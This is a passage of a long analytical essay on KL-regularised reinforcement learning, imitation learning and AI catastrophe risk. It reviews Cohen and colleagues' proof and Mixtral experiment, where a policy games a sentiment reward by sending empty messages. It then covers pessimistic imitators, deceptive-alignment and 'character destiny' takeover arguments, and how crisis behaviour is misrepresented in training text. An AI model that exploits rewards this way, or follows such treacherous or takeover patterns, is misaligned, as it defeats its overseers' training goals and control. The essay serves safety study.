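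Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't obviously help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that an action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability after training.

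### Why more data hardly helps

More data rules out more twins, but too slowly to solve the problem. As the record grows, the events in it stop being new, and the remaining new events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

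The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of a particular time step. Suppose the record is 2^40 (about a trillion) steps long. Step 2^41 has not happened yet, and describing it takes a fixed amount of code plus about six bits for the number 41. If the record were a trillion times longer, the next power of two would be step 2^81, and the number 81 takes about seven bits. So a trillion times more data makes this kind of event only about one bit harder to describe, and raises the safe KL budget by at most about 0.7 nats.

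A language model has no time-step counter, but its prompt often includes the date, and every date after the end of its training data is new. Cohen and colleagues give the more practical example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proposition counts events at any time in the future, and the simplest one might not happen until long after a system has been switched off. The relevant event for a real deployment is the simplest new one that happens while the system is running, and wars and disasters produce many candidates.

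### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's, with Mixtral itself as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

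They first tried a fixed penalty per nat, as developers usually do, but couldn't get it to work. Either the penalty was too strong for the policy to learn anything, or the policy found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per conversation. At each token, one output of the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned much less than the others.

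The policies learned to send empty messages. If the teacher sends an empty message, the student tends to send one back, and the classifier gives an empty message a neutral score of 0.5. The 20-nat policies used enough of their budget in the first few turns to get both sides sending empty messages, and continuing the pattern used almost no more of it. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat policies also used nearly all their budget on silence, but produced it less reliably.

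GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the policy that had moved less.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

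A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in that many real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people who wrote the data. This failure is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Their guess seems reasonable, though they didn't count such conversations, and web text does contain blank forms and broken transcripts.

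Cohen and colleagues also doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same. Although this halved the divergence available per token, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation took place after the switch to silence. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, not the average per token.

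Later work on mathematical reasoning supports this. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. At more than 83% of token positions, the predictions of a version trained with no KL penalty barely differed from the base model's. The figure was over 98% for a version trained with a more restrictive method. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of a response. When the team replaced a small number of the trained model's token choices with the base model's, performance fell to the base model's level. An average over all positions would barely reflect these few tokens, even though they accounted for the whole improvement.

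*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* found an imbalance between decisions and the text that carries them out. The same imbalance appears in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), where a model is rewarded when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing only the final answer incurs a smaller KL penalty than changing the reasoning as well.

### Does the argument apply to real models?

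Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learner, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative result. They argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its problems may also appear in real systems as those become more careful and open-minded. There is also some evidence that neural networks prefer simple explanations in a roughly similar way. But a real network has limited capacity and need not reserve a little probability for every short program. It might instead extend the officers' habits to the new situation with complete confidence, which would make it a better anchor than the ideal learner. It might also extend some other habit with equal confidence.

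The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant d as small, but code for a search procedure and Bayes' rule could easily take 1,000 bits. The bound would then be about 690 nats, and a budget of 2 or 20 nats might exclude the policy that the theorem describes. A long-lived agent could still follow that policy, because an average of 0.0002 nats per token adds up to 690 nats after about 3.5 million tokens.

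Even then, training would have to find the policy. The theorem establishes that one exists within the limit, but current reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what the model already tries. If the reference gives a strategy a probability of 2^(−1000), training won't sample it in any realistic number of attempts. The silent teacher was much easier to reach because a single empty message was already fairly likely and each one made the next more likely. The full theorem is more relevant to an agent that can work out an unprecedented plan.

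The experiment confirms that a base model gives too much probability to some simple behaviour and that reinforcement learning exploits this. It doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it isn't simple because it maximises the reward. The set-up also included nothing that corresponds to the alarm, so the experiment did not test whether new events make the problem worse. The bad behaviour it produced was a teacher's rudeness, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

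For the many current training recipes without a KL penalty, only the argument about leftovers is relevant, since there is no budget to exceed.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference, under the slogan "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They recommend the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

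Suppose two hypotheses about the officers remain after the alarm sounds. Under the first, which has a weight of 90%, they wait 80% of the time, send a warning 20% of the time and never fire. Under the second, which has a weight of 10%, those figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and gives firing a probability of 1%, which reinforcement learning could amplify. The pessimistic imitator waits 60% of the time, sends a warning 20% of the time, never fires, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

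If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A trained policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. So a policy within 2 nats of the imitator is also within 2 nats of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If the demonstrator never takes an action, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator never takes it either. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true description stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

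They also prove that requests for help become rare. The expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of available actions. This bound is finite but can be enormous. With ten actions, a starting weight of one in a thousand for the truth, and α set so that the guarantee fails at most 1% of the time, it comes to about 2.4 × 10^20. An imitator could ask for help at every step for longer than any system will run without violating it.

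Their toy example went much better. An imitator with about half a million hypotheses learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client actually needed a recommendation, and no client left. But the half-million hypotheses included the true description of the travel agent, and nobody can ensure that for a real person.

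In the comments on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano raised the problem of how many requests and how much computing power such a solution would need. Some hypotheses might predict people correctly until a decision that matters and then deliberately predict something harmful. If an honest model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the treacherous one starts with 2^100 times as much weight, and a method whose requests or computing power grow in proportion to that ratio is unworkable. Christiano thought a 100-bit gap would be unsurprising for models a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer requests when the person being imitated is perfectly predictable, and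 Christiano agreed that it solved the problem of too many requests in that case. He still worried about computing power, since efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time instead of many.

Nobody has built a large language model that works this way. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this for catastrophic risks without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that staying close to what people might do limits how far a system can surpass people.

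### Later proposals

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a program that developers can run with existing models. It draws an answer from one of several models chosen at random and checks how probable that answer is under all of them. It is likely to accept an answer to which the models assign similar probabilities and to reject one that only a few of them would have given. If it rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer. The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models, where the user chooses s and doesn't need to know which models those are. But even harmless language models may overlap very little in the exact text of their answers, so the program may often return nothing.

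In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen drop the reference distribution. Their agent maximises reward almost all the time. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

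Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent is never the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C. New events with short descriptions, which weakened the KL penalty most, are the ones that most reliably cause this agent to hand over control. However, each additional bit of E's complexity, K(E), doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more timid. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, isn't computable, and might build a successor without the same restriction.

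Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, assume more about the environment, including that an agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. Under these assumptions, their agent learns to perform well where some mistakes are permanent, while the share of steps on which it needs a mentor shrinks towards zero.

Every design that defers to a person needs someone competent to be available. An officer with an ambiguous radar warning may have only a few minutes, and the mentor may never have seen such a warning either. Christiano also asked whether it is safe for systems to wait and defer, because many of them might stop at once. This could happen in a new kind of crisis, since a situation that is new to one system is probably new to all of them.

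### A crisis is both unfamiliar and badly documented

Unfamiliarity and dramatised training text are different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. In an unfamiliar situation, several hypotheses fit the data but disagree, and a pessimistic imitator can detect the disagreement and ask for help. If the training text is dramatised, however, the hypotheses can all agree on the wrong answer. Suppose every plausible hypothesis has learned from thrillers and gives firing a probability of at least 7%. The lowest probability is then also at least 7%, and the imitator does not ask for help. Similarly, if five models all give an act a probability of 7%, their consensus will too. More data of the same kind would only make the models more certain.

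A language model imitates whoever wrote its training text. In situations where thrillers supply most of that text, the guarantee for the pessimistic imitator would therefore keep a trained policy close to what thriller writers would write.

A crisis combines the two problems. In the proof's ideal case, the twin program in which people behave normally until the alarm and then do something extreme is an arbitrary construction. The imitator keeps it only because nothing has ruled it out. A model trained on fiction has positive evidence for this pattern, because thousands of stories begin with a routine day at a command post and turn violent after an unprecedented event. The model may therefore give the pattern a great deal of weight.

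Making an act certain when the reference gives it probability p uses ln(1/p) nats of the KL budget. If the situation is well documented and the reference gives the catastrophic act a probability of 0.01%, this takes 9.2 nats. If the situation is new and the reference's justified uncertainty raises the probability to 1%, it takes 4.6 nats. If the reference has also learned from stories what usually happens next, and gives the act 7%, it takes 2.7 nats.

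## The argument that an imitator of humans is safe

An imitator can fail as an anchor for reinforcement learning and still be safe to run by itself. If it gives some terrible act a probability of one in a trillion, the act will almost certainly never happen unless further training makes it more likely. So the theorem on novel events, which Michael Cohen co-authored, is consistent with the defence of imitators that he and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train with reinforcement learning to be competent rather than human-like. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

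### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control of humanity and then let it die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

It follows that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to show that every step of their story is plausible, because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a safe target.

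The conclusion covers only extinction. The first premise becomes false if we replace "humanity" with "a country", and an excellent imitator of humans would occasionally stage a coup.

### Six objections

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over the whole for its own ends.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky's attention director argument (2008): predicting well requires choices about what to think about, and the part of the model that makes those choices might seize the world's resources to predict better.
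- Paul Christiano's Cartesian demon argument (2016): a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and then reproduce a harmful "mistake" that they have timed to suit themselves.
- David Krueger's simplicity of optimality argument (2019): "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler rule.
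- Gwern Branwen's character destiny argument (2022): an imitator may come to treat its own actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story.
- Yudkowsky's rational subroutine argument (2023): a model that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain that ability, and might use it to gain control over people.
- The deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others: a network might contain an agent that imitates faithfully during training, so that training leaves it alone, and pursues its own goal afterwards.

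Krueger's own post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises the concern that a good imitator of human decisions has to learn something like planning, because people plan, and will probably learn a slightly wrong version. A person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and allows that small errors may be harmless. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor capable enough to take over the world should also be capable enough to learn that humans don't plan like this, since nobody in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task.

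### A character in a story about AI

The character destiny argument, the one that depends on fiction, comes from Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. In the story, a system called HQU trains on games, web tasks and huge amounts of text. One night its training text includes an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that turns on its makers to manufacture paperclips. HQU plays the part of Clippy easily. It then notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, and assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. It begins to favour actions Clippy would take, and counts those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps climbing, and HQU breaks into a website and copies itself out.

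HQU also seeks reward, so it isn't a pure imitator. It acts on such a small probability because the reward would be enormous if it were right. Cohen and Hutter remove the reward and keep three steps. First, an imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Second, it predicts its next actions from how such a story would continue. Third, the AI in the story takes control and humanity dies out, so the imitator also takes control, with the same result.

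They think the first step is unlikely by default, because humans on Earth produced the data and there is no reason for the model to favor a different explanation. Someone could cause it deliberately by giving the model the opening of such a story, as with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. But even then, they argue, the model is imitating a human who is writing a story, and that human doesn't know how to take over the world. If you wrote a story about a superintelligence seizing power, your character would not actually seize power, even if its actions were sent straight to an internet terminal as you typed.

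The first part of the reply seems weak. Humans write stories about AIs, so a model can continue "a story about an AI" while correctly believing that "humans on Earth wrote this". Developers also routinely tell a deployed model that it is an AI, and the resulting assistant is, as Marks and colleagues argue, a character that the model plays. The deliberate set-up that Cohen and Hutter treat as a special case is therefore already partly in place, although this doesn't put the character in a story about a takeover.

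The second part is much stronger, at least for the outcome they discuss. Taking over the world requires a plan that works, and no novelist has one. But the reply doesn't cover the many disasters that require only access, not superhuman skill. If a system already has the authority to launch a missile, its launch command works whether or not the imagined author understands missiles. A thriller writer can also produce a believable threat, a false report to headquarters, or an order to arrest the opposition.

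### Imitating authors and imitating actors

Cohen and Hutter assume that the training data records which actions humans took and when. Their example of an action is the next word that a person writes, so a novelist counts as a demonstrator whose action is typing. Nobody has taken over the world by typing a novel, so the argument correctly implies that a model that types novels won't either, provided that people treat its output as a novel.

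The problem arises when a developer connects the output to real equipment and treats the character's decision as the system's decision. In the invented rates from the genre example, real officers fire on 1% of ambiguous warnings and officers in thrillers fire on 20%. An imitator of real officers that fired 20% of the time would be easy to catch, because over 1,000 warnings it would fire about 200 times, while real officers would fire about 10 times. But an imitator of thrillers should have its characters fire about 200 times, so a judge who compared its scenes with published ones would find nothing wrong.

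Training would even punish the safer behaviour. If a model of thrillers had its officers fire only 1% of the time, as real ones do, its average prediction error would be higher by

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43 nats per scene,

and further training would push the rate back up towards 20%.

The premise that a takeover would be a poor imitation and easy to detect fails for a language model, because a takeover in a novel can be an excellent imitation of human writing. A perfect predictor of novels reproduces villains, coups and massacres as often as authors write them. Many authors have written about human extinction, though very few would accept it. Low prediction error is evidence that a model writes as people write, but its characters may still behave quite unlike people.

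The same problem affects the reply to Krueger. Cohen and Hutter rely on the data to teach the imitator that people don't plan without limits, but fiction contains many characters who do, and some of them succeed.

This problem doesn't arise when writing the text is itself the act, as when a manager dismisses someone by email or an engineer types a command into a terminal. A base model that predicts such documents well is imitating what people do. This is some reason to trust base models more in ordinary office work than in a war, where most of the available text presumably describes what someone other than the author did or might have done.

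A narrower version of the argument holds for an imitator that learns from logs of human actions, which record details such as the warning on the screen, the minutes available and the button the officer pressed. If this imitator has a low prediction error, it acts much like a human, at least in situations like those in the logs. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove a formal result of this type for their pessimistic imitator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the result puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

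The narrower version also depends on the logs covering the right situations and the people in them having behaved acceptably. There are probably far too few records of real crises to train a capable language model from scratch, so developers would have to use them to correct a model already trained on everything else, and then check that the correction had worked.

### Power that nobody has had

When Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but not with the argument for it. Barnett pointed out that no human has ever taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to. We have no data on what people would do if they suddenly had that much power, and Barnett can easily imagine some using it to rule everyone else. Barnett expects imitators to be safe mainly because they probably won't be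 that powerful, but considers this a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. Grilo also thinks that most people stop wanting more at some point. Someone who received $10 million would probably invest it rather than take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. There would also be many imitators, and one would be unlikely to overpower all the others. Barnett answered that the gradual pace reflects what people can do rather than what they want. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, supposing they could get and spend it.

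Barnett seems right about the logic. Grilo may well be right that no system will gather overwhelming power overnight, but in a crisis a model may not have to gather any, because a government that puts it in charge of a missile battery immediately gives it control of the missiles.

There is at least a human record of power on that scale. People have commanded armies and governed countries, and some gave up power while others held on to it. But no one has had total control over humanity, so an imitator of actors would have to extrapolate from people with less power. An imitator of authors has plenty of material, because writers have often imagined rulers and machines with unlimited power.

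Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want human extinction, or at least mass death, and that an imitator of those people would be dangerous. Grilo answered that such groups won't be training the most powerful models, which imitate most humans. But the prompt also affects whom a model imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a long enough prompt can make a model imitate a very specific type of person, who may not be benevolent. The model may also infer a goal that the prompt never mentions and write what such a person would write to pursue it. Developers can't anticipate every context, so they can't check in advance everyone the model might imitate.

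The same paper disputes the idea that imitating humans limits a system to human abilities. The model has learned from far more text than any one person could read. It can also use tools, search through plans quickly, and run as millions of copies that exchange information much faster than people can talk. These advantages make Barnett's objection more serious, because if people have failed to take over the world only for lack of ability, history is weak evidence about how a system with human motives and greater abilities would behave. They also weaken the reply to the character destiny argument, since a model that continues a novelist's story may be able to use technical knowledge the novelist lacked.

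### Choosing whom to predict

A predictor of all authors would be much more useful if its users could choose which author it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues call their method for doing this "conditioning". They treat a prompt as an observation that a certain piece of text exists. The model infers what kind of world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts what else someone in that world would have written. A user who wants the model to predict a real officer can only supply text that a real officer would be likely to produce, because the user can't directly specify facts such as who is writing.

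Hubinger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution and described in general terms what a solution would involve. Most real articles with that title would probably do the same. When the heading also attributed the text to ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The attribution had changed the kind of document the model was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that the second text was the model's best attempt at a solution, and an introduction that promises one is of little use.

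Proponents hope to get the work humans would do under better conditions than they usually have. A prompt could specify a researcher who slept well and is in a good mood, and the user could ask for that researcher's best work repeatedly. Proponents think a carefully prompted model might safely do anything that some conceivable group of humans could do. In a crisis, the equivalent prompt would look like the duty log of a calm and experienced officer. If this worked, a model that predicts what authors write would come close to predicting how people act.

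But an instruction in a prompt is only more text for the model to continue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of telling a model to make only true statements. People given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, so a faithful predictor will sometimes write something false after it. An order to hold fire can fail for the same reason, and if the prompt resembles a thriller, the order may even make the model more likely to continue with someone shooting.

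A model may also predict what an AI would write when its users want what a human would write, and this danger worries Hubinger and colleagues most. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 ended a short article about the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. This problem grows as AI improves. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, the better the research a prompt asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it.

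Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the existence of a hostile superintelligence that would make sure the requested text appeared, in order to manipulate its readers. The chance that the AI was responsible for the text is about 1% if humans would have produced it with a probability of one in ten, but about 99% if they would have produced it with a probability of one in 100,000. Even if the model has never seen text by such an AI and isn't superintelligent itself, its best guess at what one would write could do harm.

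One remedy they consider is a prompt that describes a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. They even suggest an all-out nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. This could backfire badly with a model that has learned from novels, because almost everything written about life after a nuclear war is fiction. The prompt would make the model less likely to predict text by an AI, but more likely to predict text by a novelist.

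They also suggest requesting only what a human could plausibly have produced. This fits crises better, because a decision such as waiting for a second radar reading takes no superhuman ability. A prompt that calls for ordinary good judgement therefore gives the model little evidence that the author is an AI. But the protection disappears if the prompt states that the decision-maker is an AI, as prompts for deployed systems often do. The model is then meant to predict an AI's behaviour, and experiments have found that stories about AIs can change what it does.

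## How people act in crises, how crises are written about, and what models absorb

The comparisons so far between real officers and officers in thrillers used invented rates. For several kinds of emergency, researchers have studied what people did, using field interviews, security camera footage and lists of survivors. News reports and popular culture often get these emergencies wrong, sometimes making people look worse than they were and sometimes better. For example, they exaggerate panic in floods and earthquakes, and chivalry on sinking ships.

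### Floods, earthquakes and hurricanes

Disaster research in the United States began partly as a way to predict how the public would react to a nuclear attack. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski explain in *Metaphors Matter* (2006) that federal agencies in the late 1940s and early 1950s hoped studies of ordinary disasters would show whether people would panic and society would break down. By the 1960s, researchers had concluded that panic was not a problem in disasters. Survivors helped each other and did much of the search and rescue themselves, and there was less deviant behaviour than in normal times.

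*Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) summarised four decades of this research, including more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware and work by other groups in about three dozen countries. Most people in a disaster are frightened, but wild flight, aimless running and hysterical breakdowns are extremely rare. People usually go towards the damaged area to help. Survivors typically carry out more than 90% of rescues, and they usually start searching before the full impact is over. Crime almost always falls, despite the many stories of looting, and people give away far more than looters could steal.

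Panic flight sometimes happens. According to Quarantelli, it requires a sudden and direct threat in a small space, a way out that still seems open, and no prospect of help from anyone nearby. A fire in a nightclub or hotel is more likely to meet these conditions than a flood. The flight is usually short and involves very few people.

These are a reviewer's conclusions rather than measured rates. The summary doesn't give the fraction of people present who fled, so we can't use it to decide whether a model should give panic a probability of 1% or 0.01%. The finding on crime may also not apply everywhere, because *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994) describes looting and violent crime as rare "at least" in Western settings.

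Popular accounts of how people behave in disasters are very different from what researchers observe. According to *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, disaster researchers in the early 1950s listed six widely held beliefs about this behaviour, including that people panic and loot. Their own field studies had found little or no support for them. Quarantelli calls people running around irrationally a favourite scene in disaster films. Tierney and colleagues read two weeks of Hurricane Katrina coverage, from 29 August 2005, in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. Reporters first described survivors as if they were rioting, and later compared New Orleans to a war zone and its survivors to insurgents in Iraq. Many reports relied on rumour and later turned out to be inaccurate. In one widely circulated set of photographs, captions described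 Black people as "looting" goods and white people doing the same thing as "finding" supplies.

Tierney and colleagues chose examples instead of counting stories, and they called their observations preliminary. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew for certain what had happened in the city. Their study is good evidence of how newspapers framed the disaster, but it doesn't measure how much the newspapers exaggerated the crime.

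When Hurricane Florence reached the Carolinas, a Florida television station ran the headline "Looting already starts as Florence arrives". Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* describes this as typical of reporting that treats one isolated incident as the start of a crime wave. Tierney and colleagues describe another common pattern, in which journalists report that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting and later credit the Guard when no looting happens. A model trained on either kind of story learns from text that mentions disasters and looting together.

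People do loot in riots, but Tierney and colleagues stress that riots and disasters are different kinds of event. Even rioters are selective about which shops they loot, and they break off to see friends or go home for meals. The Katrina coverage applied a description that partly fits riots to a flood. A language model could make the same mistake. If a prompt mentions soldiers, crowds and broken shop windows, the model may continue it as a riot, and its prediction could be wrong even if it predicts behavior in actual riots accurately.

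### Street fights

The best measured rate for any of these emergencies comes from security camera footage. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 recordings of conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I be Helped?*. The camera operators had instructions to record every conflict they saw, from animated disagreements to serious violence, so the sample wasn't limited to cases bad enough for a police report.

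At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the recordings, and on average 3.76 bystanders did. The rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1.

An average of about 16 bystanders were present and only about 23% of them intervened, so most bystanders did nothing even though most victims got help. Which rate to compare a language model with depends on the prompt. The human rate of helping is closer to 23% for a prompt about what one particular onlooker does next, and about 91% for a prompt about whether anyone helps. Using the wrong rate would make an accurate model appear to have a large error.

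Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture or touch as an intervention, as well as pulling an attacker away. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* lists this broad definition as a limitation of the study. Another limitation it lists is that the cameras covered areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders had probably been drinking and may have judged the risks differently.

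Earlier studies that used other kinds of records found much lower rates. Felson and Steadman's 1983 study of official assault files found that a bystander had tried to mediate in 10.8% of cases. A later study of police files found intervention in 73.8% of cases. Observers taking notes in bars recorded attempts to calm things down in 26.2% to 39.5% of incidents. Philpot and colleagues think that files and live observation miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight.

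The studies defined intervention differently and sampled different incidents, so we can't attribute the whole gap to bad records. But police files may still have left out much of the help people gave, even though their authors presumably tried to be accurate. Even a model trained only on such files, with no novels or newspapers, could learn that bystanders rarely help.

The most famous story about bystanders, the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, also makes them look passive. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing, an account that later research has questioned. The case prompted experiments in which individuals were less likely to help when other people were present, and most introductory psychology textbooks describe this effect. Philpot and colleagues argue that repeatedly pairing the experiments with the Genovese story has left the impression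 that victims in crowds rarely get help. The experiments measured each person's willingness to help, and their results are consistent with at least one person helping in nine cases out of ten.

### Shipwrecks

People have behaved worse in shipwrecks than the usual story suggests. On the *Titanic*, about 70% of the women and children survived, compared with 20% of the men, and the evacuation became the standard example of men giving up their places in the lifeboats. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) examines whether the *Titanic* was typical, using records of 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011 with more than 15,000 people on board.

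The main analysis covers 16 ships, leaving out the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* because earlier researchers had already studied them. On these 16 ships, 17.9% of the women and 34.6% of the men survived. In the nine disasters with figures for children, children had the lowest survival rate. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only 9 of the 16 captains went down with their ships. Across all 18 disasters, women had a clear survival advantage in two, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and a clear disadvantage in 11.

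Women on the *Titanic* survived at more than three times the rate of men, but on the other ships they survived at about half the men's rate, so someone who knew only about the *Titanic* would expect the wrong pattern. Even the *Titanic* is weaker evidence of spontaneous chivalry than its reputation suggests, because the captain ordered women and children to go first and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Across the 16 ships, such an order improved women's survival relative to men's by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, although only three of those captains gave it. Women also did relatively worse on British ships, despite the tradition that chivalry at sea was especially British.

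Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in shipwrecks. But they observed who survived and had to infer from that what people did. Men are on average stronger and may have found it easier to get through crowded, tilting corridors, so women could have survived at lower rates even if some men helped them. They accept that a small disadvantage for women would be hard to interpret, but take one this large as evidence that men rarely put women first. The crew's higher survival rate is ambiguous too. It could mean that crew members neglected their duty to evacuate passengers, but they also know the ship, hear about the danger early, and have to handle the lifeboats.

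The setting can't fully explain the contrast with floods and earthquakes. A sinking ship is a small space with few ways out, which fits Quarantelli's conditions for panic, but people also help each other in confined spaces. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of research on crowds, reports that people in a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied. In a crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men. So we can't assume that a rate from one kind of emergency holds for another, even when the two look similar.

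### Crises between states

The International Crisis Behavior project's database is the closest thing to a record of how people act in confrontations between governments. It covers crises since the end of the First World War and records details such as what triggered each one, how violent it was and how it ended. Many of these crises turned violent, so a reference policy that matched the database would sometimes use violence.

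The database includes a confrontation only if leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of military hostilities. Its rate of violence therefore applies only to confrontations that had already become that serious. If an officer receives an ambiguous radar warning, waits for a second reading and finds that birds caused the first, the incident normally doesn't become an international crisis and isn't recorded. Estimating how often officers fire would also require records of false alarms, which armed forces have little reason to publish.

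Writers presumably prefer to describe dramatic crises, but not all of these end in war. The Cuban missile crisis, one of the most written-about, ended without one. A model might therefore learn a reasonable rate of war from history books and still expect every confrontation to go to the brink first. If the model were the only safeguard between an alarm and a launch, a habit of going to the brink would be dangerous even if it usually ended well.

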